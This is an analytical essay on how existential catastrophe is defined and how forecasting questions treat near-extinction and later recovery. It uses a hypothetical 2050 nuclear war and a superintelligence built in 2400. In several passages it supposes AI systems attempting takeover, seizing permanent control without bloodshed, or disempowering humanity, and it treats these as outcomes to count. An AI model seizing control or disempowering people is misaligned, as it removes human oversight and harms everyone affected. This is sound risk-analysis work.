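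The war of 2050 comes before anyone has built a superintelligence. It replaces the first attempt humanity would have made in the following years with one in 2400, so the number of attempts stays the same. A reader of MacAskill's article made the same point about climate change, arguing that a superintelligence would almost certainly solve it, so any collapse caused by climate change would come beforehand and would not increase the number of attempts.

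MacAskill gives no formula for an earlier disaster, so the following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs. In it, a failure to recover is an existential catastrophe, but a near-extinction that leads to a good superintelligence is not. Let s be the chance of near-extinction before the first superintelligence, and r the chance of recovering from it. Let p₁ be the existential risk from superintelligence if there is no setback, and p₂ the risk if a recovered society builds one.

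If near-extinction does not happen, the risk is p₁. If it does, humanity either fails to recover, with probability 1 − r, or recovers and then fails, with probability r·p₂. The possibility of near-extinction therefore changes total existential risk by

s[(1 − r) + r·p₂ − p₁]

With s at 5%, r at 95% and both risks at 10%, the result is 5% × (5% + 9.5% − 10%), or about 0.2 percentage points. The entire amount comes from the chance that nobody recovers. If recovery were certain and both attempts were equally dangerous, the war would add nothing to existential risk, despite killing billions of people.

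After a successful first transition, humanity has already survived p₁, so there is nothing to subtract. If s now means the chance of near-extinction given that success, the addition is

s[(1 − r) + r·p₂]

With the same numbers this is about 0.7 points, roughly three times as much. Someone estimating this before the first transition should also multiply by the 90% chance of getting that far, which lowers the exact figure from 0.73 to 0.65. Ord's comments give a related reason to worry more about later setbacks. If the transition carries a 10% existential risk, the future is worth 90% as much beforehand as after a success, so there is more to lose afterwards.

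The gap between early and late setbacks depends on how dangerous the two attempts are. The table keeps s at 5% and r at 95%. It gives each addition in percentage points, as estimated before the first transition.

| First attempt (p₁) | Attempt after recovery (p₂) | Near-extinction before the first superintelligence | Near-extinction after a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | +0.2 | +0.7 |
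| 5% | 20% | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| 20% | 10% | −0.3 | +0.6 |

The second row uses the risks MacAskill offered to illustrate his view that today's society is handling AI unusually well. With these risks, the order of events makes little difference, because a near-extinction at either time leads to a much more dangerous attempt. In the last row, an early war reduces existential risk by replacing a reckless attempt with a more careful one.

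MacAskill says he is unsure whether catastrophes short of extinction make later existential catastrophes more or less likely overall. He doubts that the memory of a disaster gives much protection, since the Spanish flu of 1918 did little to prepare the world for Covid-19. A reader disagreed, and thought past pandemics had helped researchers develop Covid vaccines quickly. Neither example is much evidence about a society whose ancestors nearly died out 350 years earlier.

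The failed AI takeover of 2050 does not fit neatly into either column. MacAskill lists failed takeovers among the disasters that could follow the arrival of advanced AI. But the attempt would show that the first transition had gone wrong, so the survivors' descendants could not claim that humanity had already managed one successfully. A forecaster who has already included takeovers that nearly kill everyone in p₁ would count them twice by adding them again through s.

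### Three rules for charging the loss

One simple rule attributes the loss to the last event that was enough to cause it. In the bad-recovery case, that event is the superintelligence of 2400, as it is under the outcome-based definitions. The rule gives a clear cause and date, but it attributes the loss to nuclear war only in histories where there is no recovery. If the war left society desperate enough to build a superintelligence regardless of the risk, the rule would not count the war's contribution.

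A second rule charges the war, the first catastrophe in the chain. This captures the war's long-term effects, but it also charges the war with dangers that humanity would have faced anyway. It is also hard to say where the chain starts, since the war may have grown out of a border crisis that began with a bad harvest.

A third rule is to charge each cause with the difference that removing it would make to existential risk. For nuclear war, this is how much lower the risk would be without the war, whatever the war leads to. The table shows how much risk is charged to the war under each rule, again with s at 5%, r at 95% and a 10% risk for each attempt.

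| Rule | War before the first superintelligence | War after a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the last event | 0.25 points | 0.23 points |
| Charge the first event | 0.73 points | 0.65 points |
| Charge the difference made | 0.23 points | 0.65 points |

If the war comes before the first superintelligence, charging the first event gives a figure three times as large as charging only the risk that the war added. The gap of half a percentage point comes entirely from the 10% risk that humanity would have faced without the war. If the war comes after the first superintelligence, the two rules agree, because without the war there would have been no second attempt at superintelligence.

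The third rule is the most useful for deciding what to prevent, because it measures how much preventing an event would reduce the risk. It is harder to apply to a single history. If we know that the superintelligence of 2400 ended badly, the chance that avoiding the war would have saved the future depends on what we assume about alignment. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, that chance is 90%. If each attempt has an even chance of failing in worlds where alignment is hard, and always succeeds in other worlds, we can infer from the bad ending that alignment is hard in this world, and the chance falls to 50%. If alignment is impossible, the war made no difference.

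The rule also has to specify what replaces the cause we remove. If a rival laboratory would have built an equally dangerous machine in 2401, removing only the one from 2400 would achieve almost nothing, while removing every dangerous superintelligence would save the future. In the takeover version, we might remove the attempt by supposing either that the AI systems of 2050 were safe or that nobody built them until later, and the two give different answers.

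### Why the shares need not add up

Under the third rule, the amounts charged to different causes can sum to more than the total risk. Suppose that recovery is certain and the first transition carries a 10% risk. After a successful transition, there is a 5% chance that a war forces a second attempt, which also carries a 10% risk. The total risk is then 10% + (90% × 5% × 10%), or 10.45%.

Preventing the war would remove 0.45 percentage points of risk, and making superintelligence safe at every attempt would remove all 10.45. Each share is correct, but together they add up to 10.9 points, which is more than the total risk of 10.45%. The sum is 0.45 points too high because it double-counts the histories in which humanity fails only if there is both a war and a dangerous superintelligence, so that preventing either one would be enough to avoid the failure.

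The same applies to MacAskill's nuclear example. The 0.5% he adds to the risk from nuclear war comes entirely from histories in which the second transition goes wrong. If AI causes the failure, a forecaster could just as well add that 0.5% to the risk from AI, but should count it only once in the total. Splitting it equally between the two causes would make the list add up, but neither entry would then measure how much preventing that cause could reduce the total risk.

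Shares can also sum to less than the total risk. If a pandemic and a superintelligence each have an independent 50% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 75%, but removing either one lowers it by only 25 points. In a quarter of all histories both would have been fatal, so removing just one saves nobody. In an online discussion of a study by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Elga agreed that such effects make very little difference when every risk is close to zero. According to a reply in the same discussion, 10% is already low enough. With two independent risks of 10%, the total is 19% and the shares sum to 18%, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate.

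All three rules assume that we can pick out separate events. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* argues that catastrophes don't match one-to-one with the drivers of existential risk. It recommends dividing those drivers into hazards, vulnerabilities, exposures and responses, as the UN's climate panel does. In the bad-recovery case, the superintelligence of 2400 is the hazard, while the war may have left society more vulnerable to it and less able to respond. If so, both contributed to the loss, and it makes little sense to single out one as the real cause.

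Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the problem harder by contrasting a "decisive" AI catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build on each other until they cross a critical threshold. If the recovered society collapsed after a hundred failures between 2300 and 2400 had each weakened it a little, charging the last one would be arbitrary. Removing any single failure might have changed nothing, even though removing fifty would have prevented the collapse.

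### Ord's risk factors

Ord classes indirect causes as existential risk factors, conditions that raise existential risk by making other dangers worse. War between great powers is one of his main examples. It could speed up the development of new weapons and make cooperation on pandemics or AI harder, even if the fighting itself left humanity's future intact.

*The Precipice* therefore contains two kinds of figure. The first is a list of estimates by cause. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* describes these as Ord's personal estimates of the chance that each cause leads to existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, and quotes his warning that they show only "the right order of magnitude". The second kind estimates how much one factor contributes to the total risk, including through causes already on the list. Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth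 of the one-in-six total, or 1.7 percentage points, some of which would appear in the list under AI or engineered pandemics. Adding this figure to the list would therefore count the same risk twice.

This also explains how the entry for nuclear war can be just 0.1% when great-power war accounts for about 17 times as much. A great-power war need not be nuclear, but the larger figure also includes damage done through other risks. MacAskill reads Ord's individual entries as referring mainly to direct, extinction-like outcomes, and Ord's later remarks about nuclear war fit that reading. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says one reason he did not rate the risk higher was that there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, or "a solid story" about how it could permanently end civilisation.

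A bad superintelligence 350 years later would be one such story, though not the kind Ord seems to have had in mind. He did say in 2024 that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a likely new arms race and a sharp fall in funding for work on arms control. Larger arsenals would also weaken his reason for a low estimate, which depended on the arsenals of the time.

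### Are the indirect effects of war worse than the direct ones?

poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, estimates the different routes from war to existential catastrophe separately. The post puts the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe due to great-power war at between 1% and 2%. This is close to Ord's figure, but more than 99% of it comes from one route, the use of future weapons more destructive than any that exist today.

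The model estimates the risk from that route both with and without a war. If new weapons exist and a war breaks out, poppinfresh gives a 30% to 70% chance that somebody uses them, and a 0.5% to 25% chance that their use leads to existential catastrophe. Without a war, the ranges are 5% to 30% and 0.1% to 15%. Under the rule that charges an event for the difference it made, war is charged only with the difference between the risk with a war and the risk without one. The ranges are so wide that this difference could be very large or close to zero.

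A war could also lead to existential catastrophe in two other ways. A victorious state might impose its values forever, or survivors might be too weak to withstand a second disaster. The post puts the probability of each at about 1 in 10,000, even if a war occurs. It considers the second unlikely because civilisation would probably recover quickly and, judging from history, disasters able to finish off a weakened humanity are very rare.

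A reader objected that indirect effects deserve more concern than direct extinction, especially if the coming century is unusually important. In that case, a war could do lasting harm even if it weakened society only briefly. People might have to make decisions about AI while the world was still in turmoil, or regain their technology but not their political and moral progress. In reply, poppinfresh pointed to Europe's rapid recovery after 1945 and to a study finding that heavily bombed areas of Vietnam were no poorer than others 27 years after the war. But the reply to a further comment acknowledged a hidden assumption that the dangerous period would pause while civilisation recovered.

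That concession weakens the low estimate considerably. If even a limited war raised the existential risk from superintelligence from 10% to 11%, that extra point would be 100 times the model's 1 in 10,000 estimate for vulnerability after a war. Nobody has good evidence for or against an increase of that size.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord argues that humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural risks are low, but little evidence that human-made risks are. The survivors of a great-power war would have little to fear from asteroids, and the larger danger would be the technologies they still had or those their descendants would build.

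The two sides also use different time limits. The estimate of 1% to 2% runs only to 2100, so it covers a war that leads to a reckless AI project ten years later. It doesn't cover a war that nearly causes extinction in 2050 and is followed by a bad superintelligence in 2400, unless the war had already determined that outcome.

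## How do forecasting questions treat near-extinction and recovery?

People who write forecasting questions have to decide how to classify the war of 2050. Before anyone makes a forecast, they publish resolution criteria, which are the rules for whether a question "resolves" (ends) as yes or no. Most people who have written questions about humanity's survival have avoided the term "existential catastrophe" and used the number of people alive instead.

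### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute brought together experts in fields related to existential risk and "superforecasters", people who had predicted events accurately over short periods. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts after discussing them.

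The organisers asked about two levels of disaster. A "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period before that period ends. "Extinction" includes a fall in the population to below 5,000. In the version about AI, for example, forecasters gave the probability that it would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". These were the median forecasts for 2100:

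| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists. All the figures are out of date, because the forecasters last updated them in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Both thresholds are high. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe under these rules. The war of 2050 kills 99.9% of people, most of them quickly, so the catastrophe question resolves as yes whichever ending follows. The extinction question resolves as no, because the 8 million survivors are far more than 5,000.

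Suppose that only 4,000 people live through the war, and that their descendants regain today's technology and build a superintelligence that serves them well. The extinction question still resolves as yes. Such a recovery is improbable, but a RAND researcher argues in Scientific American that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The tournament's definition of "extinction" therefore covers a disaster from which humanity fully recovers, but not the bad-recovery case, in which 8 million people survive and their descendants lose everything in 2400. It excludes that case partly because the question has a deadline of 2100. Without a deadline, the bad-recovery case would count as extinction if the superintelligence killed everyone, but not if it left billions of people alive and permanently powerless.

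Every disaster that leaves between 5,000 and about 7 billion people alive falls between the two thresholds. This range includes near-extinction, for which the tournament has no separate estimate. One reader of the results suggested adding questions about intermediate losses, such as 99% or 99.9% of the population. A fall from 8 billion people to 5,000 is a loss of 99.99994%, and the reader guessed that many forecasters had instead been estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99%, which is much more likely.

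The rules about causes are stricter than the titles suggest. The nuclear question counts deaths from a nuclear winter as well as from the explosions. An event is attributed to nuclear weapons if it would have been extremely unlikely "but for" their substantial involvement in the year before it. That one-year limit rules out any link between the war of 2050 and a superintelligence built three and a half centuries later. If reasonable people disagree about whether the event has happened, a panel of experts decides.

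The tournament's question about extinction from causes other than human activity surprisingly excludes natural pathogens in its resolution details, as *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* notes. If a natural plague left 4,000 people alive, the general extinction question would resolve as yes, but the question about non-human causes would not.

### Why the organisers did not ask about existential catastrophe

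It seems odd that a tournament named after existential risk had no question about existential catastrophe. A reader asked why, and suggested that extinction and catastrophe might be easier to turn into precise questions. Someone replying for the institute guessed that this was right, but had not been there when the organisers chose the questions.

There is better evidence about a project the institute ran after the tournament. It brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, and asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Jhrosenberg explains in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team at first wanted a definition close to Ord's. After interviewing experts, it still could not find satisfactory criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia" or, especially, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It kept extinction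 and unrecoverable collapse because advisers from the worried side thought these covered enough of what mattered.

A commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, pointed out that this leaves out a permanent totalitarian regime or a world in which humanity goes collectively insane, since neither would probably lead to economic collapse or a tiny population. It also leaves out one form of the bad-recovery case. If the superintelligence of 2400 keeps the survivors' descendants fed and numerous but permanently takes every decision away from them, there is neither extinction nor collapse.

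Even with this narrower definition, the two groups disagreed widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median pair of forecasters differed by 22.7 percentage points. The institute looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the groups together, but it expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

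The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* says the institute will use the questions that resolve by 2030 to find out whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. That would show whose views the good forecasters share, but it would not test anyone's forecast of an event in 2100, let alone of a recovery in 2400.

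### How Metaculus and Manifold word their questions

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has questions at several levels of severity. The community's forecast for *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) was 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 people taking part. The fine print that Metaculus has used for extinction also appears in *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money. It uses a definition of a human taken from a Metaculus question, which is a biological creature who descends from the people of about the year 2000 through a chain of live births, or who could have children with them. AIs and copies of human minds in computers do not count. The answer is no if even one human is alive anywhere in the universe, provided that the people who run Metaculus know about that person.

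Under this definition, 4,000 survivors would not count as extinction, though they would in the 2022 tournament. The definition would also count a good outcome as extinction if everyone in the recovered civilisation chose to live on as a mind in a machine, because no biological humans would be left. Another market, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, is about the level of AI risk that experts will later think people should have seen in 2023. It avoids this problem by counting non-biological successors as humanity if people became them voluntarily.

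Metaculus covers disasters short of extinction in its "Ragnarök" series, which defines a global catastrophe as a fall in the population of at least 10% within five years. Metaculus' forecast for *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) was 35% in September 2025. Near-extinction requires the same initial fall, followed by a total fall of at least 95% within 25 years. The war of 2050 easily meets both conditions. A disaster that killed 92% of people would count as near-extinction by the 90% threshold used so far, but not by this one.

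The 25-year window can extend past a question's scheduled resolution date. Suppose a war in 2095 kills half of humanity and hunger kills most of the rest over the next two decades. Deaths might not reach the 95% threshold until 2115, but in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the question on whether an AI catastrophe would reach that threshold is scheduled to resolve in June 2101. The organisers would have to postpone it or resolve it while people were still dying.

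The series also treats causes differently from the tournament. The Metaculus question on when an AI catastrophe will happen requires the disaster to be "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)". If AI systems turned a border crisis into the nuclear war of 2050, both AI and nuclear weapons would qualify as causes under a but-for test, since the deaths would not have happened without either. Under the Metaculus wording, somebody would have to decide which was the principal cause. A Manifold question quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* is even narrower. It covers disasters that cause a billion dollars of damage, counting each death as 10 million dollars, and requires AI actions to cause the disaster directly, so a famine years after a failed takeover might not qualify.

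These differences matter little for the story's three endings. The table shows how each rule would apply if the deadline were 2100 and causes were ignored.

| Rule | 8 million survive, good ending | 8 million survive, bad ending | 8 million survive, no recovery | 4,000 survive, full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% die within five years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population falls 95% within 25 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
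| Population falls below 5,000 | No | No | No | Yes |
| No humans left | No | No | No | No |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | No | No | Yes, if anyone can tell | No |

The columns for the good and bad endings are identical. They have to be, because nothing distinguishes the two histories until 2400.

### Do forecasters notice the thresholds?

Metaculus forecasts allow a rough check. In October 2025, the chance of a 10% fall in the world's population by 2100 stood at 33%. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI was 27%. The chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people or more was about 25%. Multiplying the three gives about a 2.2% chance of near-extinction caused by AI.

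The forecast for a much more severe outcome is almost the same, at 2% in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024). A 95% loss would leave around 400 million people, or 80,000 times as many. Both forecasts could be sensible, since an AI able to kill 95% of people might well be able and willing to kill almost all the rest. But forecasters may also have read both thresholds as "nearly everyone", as the tournament's reader suspected. Because different people answered each question, we can't tell from the forecasts which explanation is right.

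The forecasts are also unstable. The forecast chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people was 45% when 241 people had taken part, and 26% in Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), where a related-question panel shows 299 forecasters. With 45%, the product would be 4%, and the gap between the two thresholds would look more reasonable.

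### The deadline comes before the recovery

Most of these questions close around 2100. In the story, that is fifty years after the war, when the survivors' grandchildren are farming among the ruins. A panel that met then could count how many people were alive, but it would have to forecast whether civilisation would recover in order to settle a question about "unrecoverable" collapse.

Suppose the panel decides in 2100 that the survivors have only a 5% chance of recovery and resolves the question as yes. If they recover in 2400, Ada, who judges events by what they lead to, would say that the panel was wrong. Ben, who judges events by how they changed humanity's prospects, could say that it was right, given what anyone could have known in 2100. Whoever writes a question with the word "unrecoverable" therefore has to choose between their definitions, unless the question stays open until the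 survivors recover or recovery becomes impossible.

Some forecasting questions close very far in the future. In Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020), which closes in 5025, forecasters estimate how many years would pass before the population exceeded a billion again. The 56 people who had answered gave an estimate of 1,300 years. At the growth rate that Rodriguez associates with farming societies, a tenfold increase takes about 240 years, so the forecasters must expect either a fall to far below 100 million or a long period of slow growth.

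Two related questions assume that the world population falls below 400 million by 2100. Forecasters gave a 22% chance of extinction within the next 20 years and, if that did not happen, a 75% chance that the population would return to 5 billion by 3000. Together these imply about a 58% chance of returning to 5 billion, much lower than MacAskill's estimate of well over 95% for recovery after an even deadlier disaster. Some of the difference reflects real disagreement, since the 22% is hard to reconcile with Rodriguez's view that extinction would be "very unlikely" with 800 million initial survivors.

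The rest may come from the definition, since MacAskill's figure is about civilisation and Metaculus uses a population count. A society of one billion people with modern medicine, clean energy and small families would be a full recovery by any ordinary standard, but the question would still resolve as no. Only 44 people had answered the first question and 28 the second, so neither Metaculus figure deserves much weight.

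### Nobody may be left to score the question

In *AI Doom Markets*, a commenter on a long list of Manifold questions about AI points out that a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction can't collect a prize. Since traders in many of these markets can't benefit if the answer is yes, the prices work more like a poll in which people with more play money have more votes. One market on the list is about whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the applicable markets correctly.

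A Metaculus user joked that the best strategy for the extinction question was to enter the lowest probability allowed, because points would be worth having only if humanity survived. Others replied that this was a poor reason to be dishonest. One estimated a chance of about one in ten thousand that the user would be alive in 2100, Metaculus would still exist and the user would still care.

Forecasting questions would be hard to resolve after a near-extinction. Survivors could in principle settle them, but they would have no internet and no reason to look for a forecasting site's records. Nobody could count people in scattered villages accurately enough to tell 4,900 from 5,100. Even the rule that one living human means no extinction works only if news of that person reaches someone who runs Metaculus. The market on what experts will believe in 2100 has the same weakness, because it relies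 on its author's promise to poll experts, including philosophers, superforecasters and superintelligences. One trader asked what would happen if the author was dead by then.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments work by showing people how accurate they were, but existential risk offers slow feedback and few good short-term indicators of long-run outcomes. The organisers of the 2022 tournament, which Tetlock helped to report, therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best.

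This gives people a reason to forecast carefully now, and there is some evidence that those who do well at it also forecast short-term events well. It could also reward people for knowing their own group. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the institute acknowledges that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. In both groups, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of extinction. That might mean they were better judges of the risk, but there is no way to check whether they were.

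Waiting until 2100 would not do much to show which group forecasts better either. The median expert gave a 97% chance that AI will not cause extinction by then, and the median superforecaster gave 99.62%. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. According to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on four extinction questions were exactly zero, and most of these came from superforecasters. Under many scoring rules, a wrong forecast of zero earns the worst possible score, but nobody would be alive to score it after extinction.

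### Whose superintelligence?

Many forecasts begin with a condition, such as "if superintelligence is built, will humanity go extinct?" In the bad-recovery case, a civilisation that had to start again builds the superintelligence. Whether the forecast covers this case depends on details that authors often leave out.

Some forecasting questions have end dates that exclude a superintelligence built after a long recovery. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human workers cheaply and completely, had arisen by 2070. The superforecasters who replied put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Those forecasts don't cover a machine built in 2400. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), doesn't cover it either, because the question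 closes in 2036, although its title could also apply to a machine built by the survivors' descendants.

Other question wordings could count the extinction of a rebuilt civilisation. The Metaculus question on when the last human would die in an AI catastrophe covers any date before 2300, so it would count if the survivors of a near-extinction rebuilt by 2250 and an AI killed all their descendants in 2280. Few forecasters seem to have considered this possibility, since their estimate was February 2046 and the range shown beside it ended in 2086.

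The size of the effect depends on how likely near-extinction is. As an illustration, assume that there is a 5% chance of near-extinction before the first superintelligence and a 95% chance of recovery afterwards, and that any civilisation able to build a superintelligence eventually does. Use MacAskill's illustrative risks, 5% for our society and 20% for a recovered one. If the condition covers only a superintelligence built by a civilisation that was never interrupted, the answer is 5%. If it covers one built at any time by anyone's descendants, the answer is

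(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 5.7%

Neither figure includes the case in which humanity never recovers. The condition is then never met, so the forecast lapses, even though humanity has lost most of its future. Treating the conditional forecast as the total risk therefore leaves out that loss.

Sometimes the main term is as unclear as the condition. A question on another forecasting site read "Will we experience an existential catastrophe before we build AGI [artificial general intelligence]?" In the good-recovery case, Ada and Ben could again disagree, and both would need to know whether "we" includes the people of 2400.

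### A model question

A better question would treat each possible history as a separate outcome, so that people with different definitions could use the same forecast. It might read as follows.

Will a near-extinction begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2100, and if so, what will have followed by 1 January 6000? Divide 100% among these answers:

- A: No near-extinction begins in that period.
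- B: A near-extinction begins, and humanity dies out without recovering or has still not recovered by 6000.
- C: A near-extinction begins, humanity recovers, and its long-term prospects are still intact in 6000.
- D: A near-extinction begins and humanity recovers, but then loses its long-term prospects for good before 6000, through a superintelligence or in some other way.

The fine print would settle the disputed points:

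- Population: near-extinction means that the number of living people falls by at least 90% within five years. Immediate extinction also meets this threshold and belongs under B. People who have chosen to continue in a non-biological form count as living people.
- Duration: the fall counts even if numbers start to rise again at once. A recovery counts only after it has lasted for 25 years without a break.
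- Recovery: the survivors' descendants can make computer chips as good as those of 2025 from raw materials, without salvaged parts. There is no minimum population.
- Cause: for each possible cause of the near-extinction, forecasters also give the chance that it would not have happened without that cause. More than one cause can qualify. Any later loss under D has its own list of causes.
- Date: the near-extinction happens on the day the population first crosses the 90% line. A loss under D happens when people lose their last realistic chance of preventing it.
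- Settlement: a panel decides doubtful points, and treats a loss as permanent if it puts the chance of reversing it below 1%. If no panel exists, the question stays open until people can form one.

The panel resembles the "resolution council" in *Long list of AI questions*, a group that agrees to judge questions that no published source could settle. The panel could check A in 2101. For everything else, forecasters alive today would have to rely on reciprocal scoring, despite its weaknesses.

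In the story, a good recovery counts as C, a bad recovery as D and no recovery as B. If 4,000 people survive and their descendants flourish, that is also C. In the version with a failed AI takeover, the machines of 2050 are listed as a cause of the near-extinction and the machine of 2400 as a cause of the later loss, so the two can't be confused. To make a forecast conditional on superintelligence, the author would also specify whether it must come before any near-extinction or may come after a recovery.

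The year 6000 is a compromise that allows for Rodriguez's best guess of 100 to 3,700 years for recovery, but not for her pessimistic range, which runs to 33,000 years. A civilisation that recovered in 7000 would count under B, as would one that never recovered. The question also does not distinguish a superintelligence taking control in 2060 without killing many people from histories in which nothing goes wrong. Both would fall under A, so the takeover would need a separate question.

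## How much does the choice of definition change a risk estimate?

Two people who agree about everything that might happen to humanity can still give estimates of existential risk that differ by a factor of ten. Imagine someone who divides the future into 1,000 equally likely versions and sorts them by what has happened by 2100. The numbers are inventions to show the arithmetic, not estimates:

- In 20 futures, humanity is extinct.
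- In 100, a nuclear war has caused near-extinction. In 5 of these the survivors' descendants never recover, in 15 they recover and later build a ruinous superintelligence, and in 80 they recover and do well.
- In 90, AI systems have taken permanent control of the world without bloodshed.
- In 790, things go well, and continue to.

War also causes one of the 20 extinctions. The table keeps these beliefs fixed and changes only what counts as an existential catastrophe "by 2100".

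| What counts | Futures counted | Risk | War's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 20 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Any permanent loss already under way in 2100 | 115 | 11.5% | 0.6% |
| The same, plus the later ruinous superintelligences that the war adds | about 120 | about 12% | about 1.1% |
| The same, plus all 15 later ruinous superintelligences | 130 | 13% | 2.1% |
| Extinction, takeover and every near-extinction | 210 | 21% | 10.1% |

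The third row counts only the excess failures due to the war. Of the 880 futures without extinction or near-extinction, 90 (about 10%) end in a takeover. At that rate, about 10 of the 95 societies that recover would have failed even without a war, so the war adds only about 5 of the 15 failures. The fourth row attributes all 15 to the war.

Ada judges events by what they lead to. With no deadline, she would put existential risk at 13%, because humanity eventually loses its prospects in 130 futures. How she attributes the loss affects only her estimate of the risk by 2100. If she dates each loss to the event that finally causes it, the 15 losses caused by later superintelligences fall after the deadline, and her estimate is 11.5%.

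Ben, who judges events by how they change humanity's prospects, would probably give 11% on these beliefs. If a good long-run future is worth 1 and any other future 0, the expected value is 0.87 at the start and 0.80 after a near-extinction. The war therefore destroys about 8% of expected value, far less than either threshold Greaves suggests, so Ben would leave out all 100 wars and count only the 20 extinctions and 90 takeovers. He would get 21% only if he used a threshold below 8%, or if he thought recovery less likely or a recovered society more dangerous.

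His estimate can also jump. Suppose only 42 of the 100 societies that suffer near-extinction eventually do well. The war then destroys 49.5% of expected value, which is below a 50% threshold, so his estimate stays at 11%. If only 41 do well, the war destroys 50.7%, all 100 near-extinctions count as existential catastrophes, and his estimate becomes 21%. The same change raises Ada's estimate without a deadline by a tenth of a percentage point.

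The choice of definition matters even more for the share attributed to war, which varies by a factor of 100. It can also change which danger looks larger. The takeovers account for 9 percentage points of every estimate except the first. That is 15 times war's share in the second row, but less than war's share in the last row.

Of the 19 points between the first and last rows, 9 come from the takeovers and 10 from the near-extinctions. This nearly even split results from the invented inputs. Counting takeovers raises the estimate by the probability of a takeover. Counting near-extinctions followed by recovery raises it by the probability of near-extinction multiplied by the chance of recovery, here 10% × 95%, or 9.5 points. If near-extinction had a probability of 1%, counting them would add less than one point. All five rows are the same for someone who thinks that humanity will either die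 out soon or flourish.

### The dispute over "doom"

In everyday discussion, people often call their estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster their "p(doom)". The post *Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends dropping the term because it can mean many different things. It might refer to AI killing us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. The superintelligence of 2400 would fall outside both time limits. Some people also apply the term to nuclear war and climate change.

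One reader replied that the time limit hardly matters in some classic scenarios, where an AI quickly gains decisive power, because nearly all the risk falls in the few years after AGI. Another reader proposed clearer measures, including the probability that world population, economic output or an index of democracy stays below its earlier peak for a set period.

This last measure would take recovery into account. With a limit of 100 years, the war of 2050 would count in all three endings. With a limit of 1,000 years, it would not count in the good-recovery case if the population and economy regained their old size. But population and output could keep growing after a bloodless takeover, in which case only the index of democracy would show the takeover.

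A separate online argument was about disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. The writer who started it began with Bostrom's definition and claimed that someone with a p(doom) of 20% could consistently put existential risk at 90% to 98%. In the main example, AIs leave humanity the solar system and take the rest of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. The writer considered this a clear case of humanity permanently losing most of its potential, although many people would not call it doom. Such outcomes would account for the difference of 70 to 78 percentage points between the two estimates.

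The writer suspected that this ambiguity helps people on both sides. Someone can defend a low p(doom) and let listeners think that existential risk is low too. Someone else can announce a very high p(doom) that includes mild disempowerment, while expecting only about a 50% chance of extinction. In an interview, Ben Mann of the AI company Anthropic put existential risk at 0 to 10%. The writer thought this would be an unusual claim if Mann meant existential risk in Bostrom's sense and not just extinction.

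Several readers objected that this is not how people use the word "existential". When a country calls a war existential, it means the war could destroy it, not that the war might limit its future growth. Most people compare the future with what they have now, which doesn't include distant galaxies. One reader added that humanity might never have reached those galaxies anyway, because debris in orbit could block access to space or people might decide the journey was too expensive. It would be odd to call a flourishing civilisation doomed because it never reached other galaxies.

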